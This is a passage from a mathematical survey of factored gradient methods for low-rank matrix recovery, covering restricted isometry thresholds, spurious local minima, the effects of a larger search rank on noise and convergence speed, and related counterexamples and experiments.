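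Conversely, every fixed point of projected gradient descent gives a critical point of the factored loss, but that point may be a saddle. The coupled 2 × 2 example from earlier has $L=1.4$, and at $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$ the gradient has spectral norm 0.84. Projected gradient descent stays there when $\eta=0.2$. But $0.84/0.4=2.1$ exceeds $L$, so the factored loss has negative curvature at that point and gradient descent on the factors can escape.

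### Guarantees that carry over

Because of this relation, any proof that $X^*$ is the only fixed point for some step size up to $1/L$ also proves that the factored loss has no spurious second-order critical points. Ha and colleagues used this to prove a guarantee for $L/\mu<2$ at $r=r^*$. They knew of a counterexample at $L/\mu=3$ and left the range between 2 and 3 open. Teng Zhang's fixed-point theorem covers that range. It requires a step size above a lower limit, which is below $1/L$ when $r=r^*$ and $L/\mu<3$. For any step size between that limit and $1/L$, every second-order critical point corresponds to a fixed point, and $X^*$ is the only fixed point, so no second-order critical point is spurious.

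The weaker guarantee of Liu and Barber also carries over. At every second-order critical point of the factored loss, the value of $f$ is no higher than at any matrix of rank below $r/(L/\mu)^2$. Ha and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee of this kind for factored methods. A fixed point may be a saddle of the factored loss, so counterexamples do not transfer as easily, and Ha and colleagues had to construct a new one to show that the bound is tight.

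The relation concerns exact critical points, but practical algorithms reach approximate ones. It also doesn't cover convergence speed, so Zhang's linear rate for projected gradient descent does not carry over to the factors.

### A good start followed by fast convergence

Procrustes Flow, the algorithm of Tu and colleagues, has a guaranteed rate at $r=r^*$ because it uses both methods in turn. It takes a few projected gradient steps from the zero matrix, computes the singular value decomposition $C\Sigma D^{\top}$ of the result, and then runs gradient descent on the factors, starting from $U=C\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $V=D\Sigma^{1/2}$. Up to scaling, the first projected step truncates $\sum_i y_iA_i$ to rank $r$. Starting the factored descent from this matrix, with no further projected steps, is called spectral initialisation. For Gaussian measurements of an $n\times n$ matrix, spectral initialisation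 suffices when $m$ is of order $nr^2\kappa^2$. With several projected steps, order $nr$ is enough.

Progress needs a measure of distance that ignores rotations. In the symmetric case, with $X^*=U^*U^{*\top}$, it is

$$\mathrm{dist}(U,U^*)=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert U-U^*R\rVert_F.$$

Finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which gives the algorithm its name. If $\delta_{6r}\le1/10$, about $\log(\sqrt r\,\kappa)+2$ projected steps bring the distance below a quarter of the smallest singular value of $U^*$. The factored steps that follow use a step size of $\eta$ divided by the squared spectral norm of the initial factor, with $\eta\le36/425$. Each one multiplies the bound on the squared distance by $1-0.32\,\eta/\kappa$.

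For $r=2$ and $\kappa=10$, five projected steps are enough. The bound on the distance then takes about 510 factored steps to halve, compared with about 50 for $\kappa=1$. Projected gradient descent has no such dependence on $\kappa$ near the answer. For rectangular matrices, the theorem requires the stricter condition $\delta_{6r}\le1/25$ and a smaller step size.

Since $\kappa$ is usually unknown, Tu and colleagues also give a stopping test for the first phase in the symmetric case. If the residual norm is at most 0.15 times the $r$-th singular value of the current matrix, the factors are close enough. They recommend switching to factors for large matrices and for measurements that allow fast multiplication. For small, dense problems, they say that using projected steps throughout may be faster.

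### Starting anywhere: the threshold rises to one half

A landscape theorem removes the need for a good initialisation by showing that every second-order critical point is a global minimiser. Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved this for symmetric matrix sensing under $\delta_{2r}<1/5$. They also constructed problems without restricted isometry with spurious local minima, so some condition on the measurements is necessary.

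Later work raised the limit on $\delta$. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) showed that $1/2$ is the exact threshold when the true rank is one, and gave a guarantee for larger $\delta$ when the starting point is good enough. In 2021 Richard Zhang extended the sharp threshold to symmetric matrices of any rank, and McRae and Zhang did the same for rectangular matrices without a balancing penalty.

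| Year | Result, for $r=r^*$ | Factored form | Limit on $\delta_{2r}$ | Limit on $L/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | $UU^{\top}$ | 1/5 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | Ha and colleagues | $UV^{\top}$, no penalty | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2019 | *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* | $UU^{\top}$, rank one | 1/2 | 3 |
| 2021 | Richard Zhang | $UU^{\top}$, any rank | 1/2 | 3 |
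| 2026 | McRae and Zhang | $UV^{\top}$, no penalty | 1/2 | 3 |

The number of Gaussian measurements in the standard bound grows like $1/\delta^2$, so relaxing the requirement on $\delta$ from $1/5$ to $1/2$ reduces it by a factor of about six. Convex methods based on the nuclear norm are guaranteed to recover the matrix whenever $\delta_{2r^*}<1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, but factored descent at $r=r^*$ may fail when $\delta_{2r^*}$ is between 0.5 and 0.71.

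The quadratic loss that Teng Zhang used to show that small steps can get stuck also shows what happens at $1/2$. Take $r=r^*=1$, $\mu=1$ and $L=3$. With the symmetric factor $u=(a,b)$ and $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, the loss is

$$a^4+b^4+4a^2b^2-2a^2-b^2+1.$$

The loss is zero at the solutions $(\pm1,0)$. At $(0,1/\sqrt2)$ it is $3/4$, its gradient is zero, and its curvature is 0 in the direction of $a$ and 4 in the direction of $b$. This point is therefore a second-order critical point, but it gives the wrong matrix. The loss falls along a curved path away from it, but only by about $3a^4$, so gradient descent from $(0.01,0.7)$ with step size 0.1 needs about 4,000 steps to get away. The corresponding point is a strict local minimum at $(0,\sqrt{0.6})$ when $L=4$ and a strict saddle at $(0,\sqrt{1/3})$ when $L=2$.

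Such points can trap practical algorithms. *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018) gives an example with $\delta=1/2$ where stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, fails from 12 per cent of random starts.

Even below the threshold, a landscape theorem does not bound the running time. Hou and colleagues note that gradient descent from a random start can, in the worst case, take exponentially long to escape saddles, although experiments show nearly linear convergence. They prove that tangent-first steps on the low-rank surface itself reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, up to a constant factor. Their proof covers the fully observed loss and assumes that the singular values of the iterates stay apart.

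### Clipping the factors for matrix completion

None of these thresholds applies to matrix completion, since a single unobserved entry rules out restricted isometry. Matrix completion instead assumes that the matrix spreads its weight over many entries. Chen and Wainwright (2015), in *Fast low-rank estimation by projected gradient descent*, enforce this by projecting the factor onto a convex set after each step. The projection in their title refers to this operation, not to truncating singular values.

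For a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix $X^*=U^*U^{*\top}$ whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, they measure the spread by the incoherence parameter

$$\nu=\frac{n\,\max_i\lVert U^*_i\rVert^2}{r\,\lVert U^*\rVert^2},$$

where $U^*_i$ is the $i$-th row and the norm in the denominator is the spectral norm. If all rows are equally long, $\nu=1$. For a rank-one matrix with a single nonzero entry, $\nu=n$. After each gradient step, the algorithm shortens every row longer than $\sqrt{2\nu r/n}\,\lVert U^0\rVert$ to exactly that length, where $U^0$ is the initial factor. This takes time proportional to $nr$, but it requires a value for $\nu$.

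The set of factors with bounded rows is convex, so projecting onto it never moves two points further apart, whereas truncating singular values can. Rotating a factor doesn't change its row lengths, so if the set contains one factor of the answer, it contains all the rotated copies, and descent can approach whichever is nearest.

Suppose the algorithm observes each entry independently with the same probability. Chen and Wainwright prove linear convergence at $r=r^*$ once the expected number of observations exceeds a constant times the larger of $\nu rn\log n$ and $\nu^2r^2n$. The initial factor must lie within $\lVert U^*\rVert/5$ of $U^*$, up to rotation. To find such a factor, they fill the unobserved entries with zeros, truncate the result to rank $r$, take a factor and clip its rows. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to $U^*$ by at most $1-c/(\nu^2r^2)$ for some constant $c$,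 until noise dominates. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the final mean squared error per entry is of order $\sigma^2rn/m$, the best rate any method can achieve.

A different loss improves the dependence on $\nu$ and $r$. *Low-rank matrix recovery with composite optimization* (Charisopoulos, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps the bound on row lengths but minimises the norm of the residual instead of its square. This loss has a crease at the solution, so its slope stays large as the error shrinks. Near the solution, when all nonzero singular values equal one, a subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with creases) multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1-c/(\nu r)$ at each step. Another method, which needs more computation because it solves a convex subproblem at each step, halves the distance each time.

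### When non-negative factors create local minima

Other convex constraints can do more harm. In clustering and image analysis, the factors often have to be non-negative, and the projection replaces negative entries with zero. Richard Zhang (2026), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, proves that this constraint can create spurious local minima for every $\delta>0$ and at every search rank.

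His construction is easy to follow in two dimensions. Let $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $u=(a,b)$, and take the loss

$$\tfrac12\lVert uu^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F^2+\tfrac14(a^2-1)(b^2-0.2\,ab),$$

which has $\delta\approx0.25$. Without the constraint there are no spurious local minima, since $\delta$ is below $1/2$. At $(0,0.5)$ the slope in the direction of $b$ is zero, and the slope in the direction of $a$ is $0.025$. The loss therefore falls only towards negative $a$. Unconstrained descent with small steps goes that way and reaches $(-1,0)$, which is a correct factor because $u$ and $-u$ give the same matrix. The constraint excludes that copy, so $(0,0.5)$ becomes a strict local minimum with a loss of about 0.47.

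Once the true rank exceeds one, the non-negativity constraint can cause trouble even when every entry is observed. Suppose three identical points lie at $(1,0)$ and one lies at $(0,1)$, and we want to recover their coordinates from the 4 × 4 matrix of inner products. Zhang's bad factor places the three points at $(1/\sqrt2,1/\sqrt2)$ and the fourth at the origin. To fit the fourth point, its row would have to grow at right angles to the others, in the direction of $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, but the constraint rules out both. Any small non-negative row overlaps so much with the other three that the loss rises. The two clusters are perfectly separated and the answer is obvious, so computational hardness cannot be the cause of the failure.

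Zhang does confirm that the landscape is benign when the true rank is one and every entry is observed, and he reports that projected methods with non-negative factors often succeed in practice. One successful clustering method also fixes the Frobenius norm of the factor, which he suggests may prevent this kind of collapse. If the true rank is one or two and $\delta$ is small, one can avoid the problem by recovering the matrix without the constraint and then extracting non-negative factors from it.

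## What a larger search rank does to local minima and noise

Raising the search rank above the true rank relaxes the condition on the measurements. For noiseless data, every second-order critical point of the factored loss gives $X^*$ if

$$\delta_{r+r^*}<\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{r^*/r}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac L\mu<1+2\sqrt{\frac r{r^*}}.$$

At $r=r^*$ the general condition reduces to the limit of $1/2$ from the previous section. Richard Zhang (2021) proved the general condition for symmetric matrices in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*. In April 2026 McRae and Zhang proved it for rectangular matrices and extended it to noisy data. Teng Zhang's theorem on projected gradient descent has the same threshold.

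| $r/r^*$ | Limit on $\delta_{r+r^*}$ | Limit on $L/\mu$ | Rank $r+r^*$ at which it must hold | Gaussian measurements, relative to $r=r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | $2r^*$ | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 5 | $5r^*$ | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3/4 | 7 | $10r^*$ | 2.2 |

The last column uses the standard bound of order $k/\delta^2$, by which the cheapest choice is $r=r^*$.

Richard Zhang (2022) extends the symmetric result to other convex losses in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, and writes the condition as $r>\tfrac14(L/\mu-1)^2r^*$. For any fixed curvature ratio $L/\mu$, a search rank that is a constant multiple of $r^*$ is therefore enough. For the ratio of 19 in the earlier example of correlated variables, the multiple is 81.

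The only previous guarantee for arbitrary $L/\mu$ required $r$ to be at least the matrix dimension. At that search rank, a full-rank matrix has no normal space, so a zero factored gradient means that the whole gradient is zero. At a matrix of lower rank, the second-order condition implies the same. Every second-order critical point is therefore a global minimiser, but the factors contain at least as many numbers as the matrix.

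The threshold is exact, but the counterexamples in Zhang's 2021 paper did not show this for all ranks. They started at $\delta=1/(1+1/\sqrt{r-r^*+1})$, which agrees with the guarantee only when $r^*=1$ or $r=r^*$. With $r^*=2$ and $r=8$, they left the range from 0.67 to 0.73 open. Later counterexamples closed this gap, and McRae and Zhang give versions for every pair of ranks, with or without a nuclear-norm penalty.

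Increasing the search rank reduced failures in Zhang's simulations on such counterexamples. On a 4 × 4 problem of true rank 1, whose isometry constant is $1/2$ at every relevant rank, stochastic gradient descent failed from 11 of 100 random starts at search rank 1 and from none at search rank 2. In a harder test, Zhang started accelerated gradient descent within 0.05 of a known bad point on a 5 × 5 problem of true rank 2. About 95 of 100 runs stayed there at search rank 3, and all 100 succeeded at search rank 4. They succeeded even though the theorem requires a search rank strictly above 4 for that problem's curvature ratio of about 3.83.

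### Why extra rank helps

For factored critical points, a shorter argument than Teng Zhang's produces the ratio $r/r^*$, at the price of a slightly weaker limit. Let $X=UV^{\top}$ be a second-order critical point and let $E=X-X^*$. As the previous section showed, the gradient at $X$ has no tangent part, and its spectral norm is at most $L\sigma_r(X)$. The normal part of $E$ is $-X^*_N$, so

$$\langle\nabla f(X),E\rangle=-\langle\nabla f(X),X^*_N\rangle\le L\,\sigma_r(X)\,\lVert X^*_N\rVert_*.$$

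Because the gradient is zero at $X^*$, the left-hand side is at least $\mu\lVert E\rVert_F^2$. A wrong matrix can satisfy both bounds only if $\sigma_r(X)\lVert X^*_N\rVert_*$ is large compared with the squared error.

Suppose that $X$ and $X^*$ share no row or column directions. Then $X^*_N=X^*$ and

$$\lVert E\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert X^*\rVert_F^2\ge r\,\sigma_r(X)^2+\lVert X^*\rVert_F^2\ge2\sqrt r\,\sigma_r(X)\,\lVert X^*\rVert_F.$$

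Since $X^*$ has rank $r^*$, its nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt{r^*}\,\lVert X^*\rVert_F$. Combining the inequalities gives

$$\mu\lVert E\rVert_F^2\le\frac L2\sqrt{\frac{r^*}r}\,\lVert E\rVert_F^2.$$

If $L/\mu<2\sqrt{r/r^*}$, this is possible only when $E=0$. McRae and Zhang prove that overlap between $X$ and $X^*$ cannot worsen the bound. They reach the sharp limit, $1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$, by weighting the tangent and normal parts of $E$ differently before comparing them with the gradient.

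But the argument treats $L$ and $\mu$ as fixed, and their ratio can grow with $r$. Zhang warned in 2021 that the constant at the higher rank should not be much larger than at the lower one.

### A problem that gets worse at higher rank

McRae and Zhang turn this warning into a counterexample. In its simplest form, the true matrix $X^*$ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. With $E=X-X^*$, the loss is

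$$f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert E\rVert_F^2-\tfrac5{96}\bigl(2E_{11}-E_{22}-E_{33}-E_{44}-E_{55}\bigr)^2.$$

The second term removes part of the error from the loss. It has its full effect only on errors that involve all five diagonal entries in the right proportions, which have rank 5. The curvature along the direction of these errors is $1/6$, against a maximum of 1. Along rank-2 directions it is at least $23/48$, so the curvature ratio at rank 2 is only 2.09.

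The natural candidate for a spurious local minimum has zero in the first diagonal entry and equal positive numbers in the next $r$ entries. These numbers partly cancel the loss from the missing entry. The table gives the value that reduces the loss most and the size of the gradient in the first entry. If the size of the gradient exceeds that value, the factored loss curves downwards towards $X^*$ and descent can escape.

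| Search rank $r$ | $L/\mu$ at rank $r+1$ | Limit on $L/\mu$ | Wrong entries | Gradient in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The data and the true matrix are the same in every row. At search ranks 1 to 3, the theorem applies and there are no spurious local minima. At search rank 4, the matrix with four entries of $5/14\approx0.36$ is a spurious local minimum with loss $1/7$. McRae and Zhang report that, in constructions like this one, local optimisation from random starts occasionally ends at such points.

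In a larger matrix, adding a fifth column to each factor lets descent escape this trap, because the trap then has rank below $r$ and a nonzero gradient. However, the theorem gives no guarantee at $r=5$ or $r=6$. From $r=7$, where its limit on the curvature ratio is 6.29, it again rules out every spurious minimum, because the ratio cannot exceed 6.

A larger search rank can introduce spurious local minima even when the measurements are good at low rank. For any positive $\delta_{2r^*}$, however small, McRae and Zhang construct measurements that produce a spurious local minimum at some larger search rank. With a true rank of 1 and $\delta_2\approx0.05$, a search rank of 19 is enough. No two matrices give the same measurements in these examples, so the problem is entirely in the optimisation. The usual advice to overestimate the rank is sound if $\delta_k$ stays flat as $k$ increases beyond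 $2r^*$.

### The same pattern with Gaussian measurements

Adversarial examples might not represent ordinary data, so McRae and Zhang also varied the search rank in their experiment with 475 noiseless Gaussian measurements of a 50 × 51 matrix of rank 2. Both nonzero singular values were 1. For each search rank, they ran a second-order Newton trust-region algorithm from random starting factors and averaged the error over 50 draws of the measurements.

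The landscape seemed benign at search rank 2, but spurious local minima appeared at slightly larger search ranks and disappeared again as the rank rose further. The constructed example follows the same pattern, but nobody has yet explained it for Gaussian measurements. The experiment covers only one matrix size and one number of measurements, close to the fewest that work, so it does not show how common the effect is when measurements are plentiful.

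Recovery at high search rank is also partly due to a small nuclear-norm penalty, with weight 0.0001. At search rank 5 the allowed matrices have 480 degrees of freedom, more than the number of measurements, so some different matrices must give identical measurements. The penalty makes the global minimiser unique. Without it, a benign landscape would guarantee that descent fits the data, but not that it recovers the true matrix.

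One general result for large search ranks does not use restricted isometry. If $r$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{2m}$, then after a small random linear perturbation of the penalised loss, every second-order critical point is almost surely a global minimiser. With $m = 475$ measurements, this means a search rank above 30. McRae and Zhang note that the perturbation is artificial, but that without it bad critical points can persist above this rank.

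### What extra rank does to noise

Suppose now that the data are $y=\mathcal A(X^*)+\xi$. A matrix of higher rank can fit more of the noise $\xi$, and the usual remedy is to penalise large factors:

$$\tfrac12\lVert\mathcal A(UV^{\top})-y\rVert^2+\frac\lambda2\bigl(\lVert U\rVert_F^2+\lVert V\rVert_F^2\bigr).$$

The smallest value of the penalty among all factors with a given product $X$ is $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_*$, so the loss with this penalty is a factored form of McRae's penalised loss, which statisticians call the matrix LASSO.

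Let $\omega=\lVert\sum_i\xi_iA_i\rVert$ be the spectral norm of the noise as the gradient sees it, and write $\delta_{\mathrm{crit}}$ for the threshold $1/(1+\sqrt{r^*/r})$. If $\delta_{r+r^*}<\delta_{\mathrm{crit}}$, McRae and Zhang prove that every second-order critical point satisfies

$$\lVert UV^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F\le\frac{6\sqrt{r^*}\,\lambda+\sqrt{r+r^*}\,\max(\omega-\lambda,0)}{\delta_{\mathrm{crit}}-\delta_{r+r^*}}.$$

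The first term is the shrinkage error, which arises because the penalty shrinks every singular value, including the $r^*$ that belong to $X^*$. The second is the excess noise, which the penalty is too weak to suppress. It is the only term in the numerator that grows with the search rank.

An example with every entry observed makes the trade-off visible. Let $X^*$ have four singular values equal to 10, and let the noise be a matrix with fifty singular values equal to 1, in directions perpendicular to those of $X^*$. Then $\omega=1$. The penalised estimate subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value of the data, stopping at zero, and keeps the $r$ largest. Its Frobenius error is:

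| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Search rank 4 | Search rank 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

With no penalty, search rank 40 admits 36 noise directions and the error is $\sqrt{36}$. At $\lambda=\omega$ the noise directions disappear and the error no longer depends on the search rank. A larger penalty only shrinks the true singular values further. The first row contains a zero because the noise in this example is perpendicular to $X^*$; in general, some noise also falls on the directions of $X^*$.

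When the penalty is weaker than the noise and $r$ is many times $r^*$, the error can therefore grow like $\sqrt r$, and an example by McRae and Zhang shows that no better analysis could remove this growth. If $r$ is at most a small multiple of $r^*$, the extra rank increases the error by only a constant factor, even with no penalty. A penalty with $\lambda$ close to $\omega$ removes the growth at any search rank that satisfies the isometry condition, and for Gaussian noise the resulting error is the best possible up to a constant factor.

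This requirement is milder than McRae's earlier condition that $\lambda$ be at least $16\,\omega$ for the penalised solution to have low rank. Users still need an estimate of $\omega$, which depends on the unknown noise. The bound also weakens as the isometry constant approaches the threshold.

*Geometric Analysis of Noisy Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2023) had already bounded the distance from any local minimum to $X^*$ for noisy, over-parameterised problems. It also shows that, for any isometry constant, each local minimum is either close to $X^*$ or far from it, with none in between.

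### Convex recovery and global minima

Convex methods avoid local minima altogether by working with the full matrix. One of them, the matrix Dantzig selector, minimises the nuclear norm among all matrices whose gradient has spectral norm at most $\lambda$. Cai and Zhang established its sharp threshold, which is

$$\delta_k<\sqrt{1-\frac{r^*}k}\qquad\text{for }k\ge\tfrac43r^*.$$

At $k=2r^*$, this threshold equals the limit of $1/\sqrt2$ from the previous section. The next table compares it with the factored threshold at the same rank $k$, which corresponds to the search rank $r=k-r^*$.

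| Rank $k$ | Factored method | Convex method |
|---|---|---|
| $2r^*$ | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| $5r^*$ | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| $10r^*$ | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The convex method succeeds if its condition holds at any one of these ranks. For the factored method, the choice of $r$ determines the rank at which the condition must hold. For example, if $\delta_{2r^*}=0.6$, raising the search rank from $r^*$ to $6r^*$ rules out spurious local minima provided that $\delta_{7r^*}$ is at most 0.707, which is below the factored method's limit of 0.710 at that rank. If $\delta_k$ grows faster with $k$, raising the search rank may not rule them out. McRae and Zhang therefore ask whether scalable nonconvex methods can ever match what convex ones recover.

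*Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (Richard Zhang, August 2026) bounds the error of global minimisers of the penalised loss. If $\delta_{2r^*}<1/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda$ is at least a certain multiple of $\omega$, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{r^*}\,\lambda$ at every search rank $r\ge r^*$. Neither the threshold nor the constant depends on $r$, so extra rank does not weaken this guarantee, although it can make the right matrix harder to find.

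To see why earlier proofs for the penalised problem fell short of the sharp threshold, we can split the singular values of the error into the $r^*$ largest and the rest. We write $H$ for the Frobenius size of the first group and $T$ for the sum of the second group divided by $\sqrt{r^*}$. Restricted isometry gives $H\le\rho\,T$ plus a noise term, where $\rho=\delta/\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ at $k=2r^*$. The Dantzig selector never returns a matrix with a larger nuclear norm than $X^*$, so $T\le H$. These two inequalities bound the error if $\rho<1$, or equivalently $\delta<1/\sqrt2$.

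A penalised estimate can have a larger nuclear norm than $X^*$. Older proofs allowed for this by using $T\le3H$, which requires $\rho<1/3$ and lowers the limit to about 0.32. Zhang instead uses $T\le H+D$, where $D$ is the amount by which $T\le H$ fails. Global optimality keeps $D$ small when the penalty is large enough, so the condition remains $\rho<1$.

The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to predict actual errors. At $\delta_{2r^*}=0.5$ the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be about $7.5\,\omega$, and its explicit error bound is about $955\sqrt{r^*}\,\lambda$. The theorem also gives no way to find the global minimiser.

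A practical procedure can sometimes certify a global minimum. It runs local optimisation at a modest search rank, adds a column of zeros to each factor, and tests whether the enlarged point is still a second-order critical point. If it is, the matrix minimises the convex problem. If not, the loss falls in some direction, and optimisation continues at the higher rank. In the counterexample above, this test detects the spurious critical point at search rank 4. In the worst case, however, the rank keeps rising until factoring gives no computational saving.

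### Sensitivity differs between solutions of the same rank

Error bounds of this kind apply to all critical points at once, so they do not distinguish robust solutions from fragile ones. In their October 2026 study, Shi and Ma compare individual solutions for symmetric matrices. They pair a solution $\hat X$ computed from noisy data with a solution $\hat X_0$ of the noiseless problem, and divide the distance between them by the norm of the noise.

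For full-rank solutions and sufficiently small noise, their theorem gives

$$\lVert\hat X-\hat X_0\rVert_F\le\frac{2\sqrt{1+\delta_{2r}}}{1-\delta_{2r}-\gamma}\,\lVert\xi\rVert.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue in the normal part of the gradient, divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\hat X$. With $\delta_{2r}=0.2$, the factor multiplying the noise is 4.4 at $\gamma=0.3$ and 22 at $\gamma=0.7$. A larger search rank tends to worsen the bound because $\delta_{2r}$ grows and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue shrinks. However, two solutions of equal rank can have very different values of $\gamma$.

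When $r>r^*$, the theorem applies only if the measurements are not good enough to exclude spurious critical points. This is because the noiseless partner $\hat X_0$ has rank $r$, so it cannot be $X^*$, which has rank $r^*$, and must be a spurious critical point.

Shi and Ma also designed an algorithm to steer towards less sensitive solutions. During the first quarter of the run, it adds two terms to the gradient. One protects the smallest eigenvalue, and the other reduces negative normal curvature, which the algorithm estimates from random directions. Both terms fade out, and the run finishes on the original loss. They tested it on matrices with 50 to 150 rows, true ranks from 2 to 5 and search ranks from 5 to 12.

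The reported reductions in sensitivity relative to a plain run are 18–29 per cent for measurements that treat all directions alike and 87–89 per cent for "weak-tail" measurements. The latter use vectors whose components outside the column space of $X^*$ are only 0.35 times their normal size, which makes errors in those directions hard to detect. The 87–89 per cent range comes from a controlled comparison in which the noisy and noiseless runs share a starting point. When each run starts from its own data, as it would in practice, the median reduction is 82 per cent for weak-tail measurements and about 21 per cent for the others. For 1000 × 1000 matrices, the weak-tail figure falls to 43 per cent.

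Accuracy also improved, and 73 of the 75 main test problems had both lower sensitivity and lower error. But the theory does not explain these gains. At the final solutions, the median $\gamma$ was 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as in the plain runs, and the smallest eigenvalue was lower. Both changes worsen the bound. Subgradient descent on absolute residuals, followed by the same finishing steps but without such steering, reduced sensitivity nearly as much, by 22 per cent over all 75 problems compared with 25 per cent for the new algorithm. It also lowered the error in every problem.

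### When the true matrix is not a local minimum

The sum of absolute residuals is a standard robust loss because a few grossly wrong measurements affect it less than they affect a sum of squares. In experiments, subgradient descent on this loss recovers $X^*$ even when the search rank is far too large and global minimisers fit the corrupted data exactly. A local minimum at $X^*$ would explain this.

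Ma and Fattahi (2023), in *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?*, prove that the factors of the true matrix $X^*$ are often not local minima when the search rank $r$ exceeds the true rank $r^*$. They study symmetric $n\times n$ matrix sensing with $m$ measurements, some of them corrupted. Ignoring constants, all factors of $X^*$ are strict saddles when $m$ lies between $nr^*$ and $nr$. Within distance $t$ of each factor, the loss can fall by an amount of order $t^2$. Once $m$ exceeds the order of $nr$, the factors become global minimisers.

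In matrix completion, suppose the recorded value of a diagonal entry $X^*_{ii}$ is slightly too large and the factor $U$ has one spare column of zeros. Putting a small number $t$ in row $i$ of that column raises the $i$-th diagonal entry of $UU^{\top}$ by $t^2$ and changes no other entry, so the fit to the erroneous entry improves and the loss falls. One spare column and one such error are enough to cause this, even if every entry is observed.

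The algorithm still finds $X^*$. In one experiment, Ma and Fattahi used a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, a search rank of 20 and 90 measurements, about 10 per cent of them corrupted. They started the subgradient method close to a true factor, and in many runs it converged to a true solution instead of moving away to fit the corrupted data.

The usual theorems on escaping saddles do not rule this out, because they assume a smooth loss. For nonsmooth losses, escape is guaranteed only from "active" saddles, where the loss is smooth along some surface, curves downwards within that surface and rises sharply away from it. Ma and Fattahi conjecture that at least some true solutions are saddles that are not active, which can attract a descent method from a substantial share of random starting points.

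## Why factored gradient descent slows down, and how to speed it up

A search rank above $r^*$ can slow factored gradient descent even when it doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. The extra columns of the factors have to shrink to zero, and they shrink more slowly as they get smaller.

### One redundant direction

Let $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, with every entry observed, and take search rank 2 with a single factor $U=\mathrm{diag}(a,x)$. Half the usual loss, which saves some factors of 2, is

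$$\tfrac14\lVert UU^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F^2=\tfrac14(a^2-1)^2+\tfrac14x^4.$$

The first column carries the signal and the second is redundant. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, keeps $U$ diagonal and follows

$$a'=-a(a^2-1),\qquad x'=-x^3.$$

Near $a=1$ the error $e=a-1$ obeys $e'\approx-2e$, so it shrinks like $\exp(-2t)$, which is linear convergence. In the redundant direction the loss is quartic, and the solution is

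$$x(t)^2=\frac{1}{1/x(0)^2+2t}\approx\frac1{2t}.$$

The redundant column adds the singular value $s=x^2$ to the matrix. Suppose $s$ is 0.01 and we want to reduce it to $10^{-8}$ with step size $1/2$. Each step changes $s$ to $s(1-s/2)^2$, which raises $1/s$ by about one, so this takes about 100 million steps. A gradient step of the same size on the full matrix halves $s$ each time, so 20 steps are enough.

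The difference comes from the chain rule. When $U$ follows the gradient, the matrix $X=UU^{\top}$ moves according to

$$X'=-\bigl(\nabla f(X)\,X+X\,\nabla f(X)\bigr).$$

Factoring thus multiplies the gradient by the matrix itself. In a direction where $X^*$ has singular value $\sigma$, the error shrinks at rate $2\sigma$, so the smallest nonzero singular value determines the overall rate and a large $\kappa$ slows the method. Since $\sigma$ is zero in a redundant direction, *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang) treats over-parameterisation as the extreme case of ill-conditioning, with $\kappa$ taken to infinity.

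A single spare column is enough to cause the slowdown. In *On the Computational and Statistical Complexity of Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing*, Zhuo, Kwon and colleagues ran factored gradient descent on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 200 noiseless measurements. The error fell linearly to machine precision at search rank 3, but at search rank 4 it fell quickly at first and then only sublinearly.

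### An upper and a lower bound

Zhuo and colleagues prove that the decay is no slower than in the example. Their theorem covers symmetric matrix sensing with step size $1/(100\,\sigma_1(X^*))$, starting from a point whose spectral error is at most $0.07\,\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)$. Given $r^2\kappa^2n$ random measurements, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the spectral error falls below any $\varepsilon$ within a constant multiple of $\sigma_1(X^*)/\varepsilon$ steps. The error therefore decays at least as fast as $1/t$, and the squared error as $1/t^2$.

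The proof splits $U$ into a signal part, inside the column space of $X^*$, and a redundant part, perpendicular to it. If every entry is observed, the signal part converges linearly throughout, and only the redundant part is slow. With finitely many measurements, the gradient in the signal directions also includes a small fraction of the redundant error. The signal error then falls linearly until it is about the size of that fraction, and then it slows down too.

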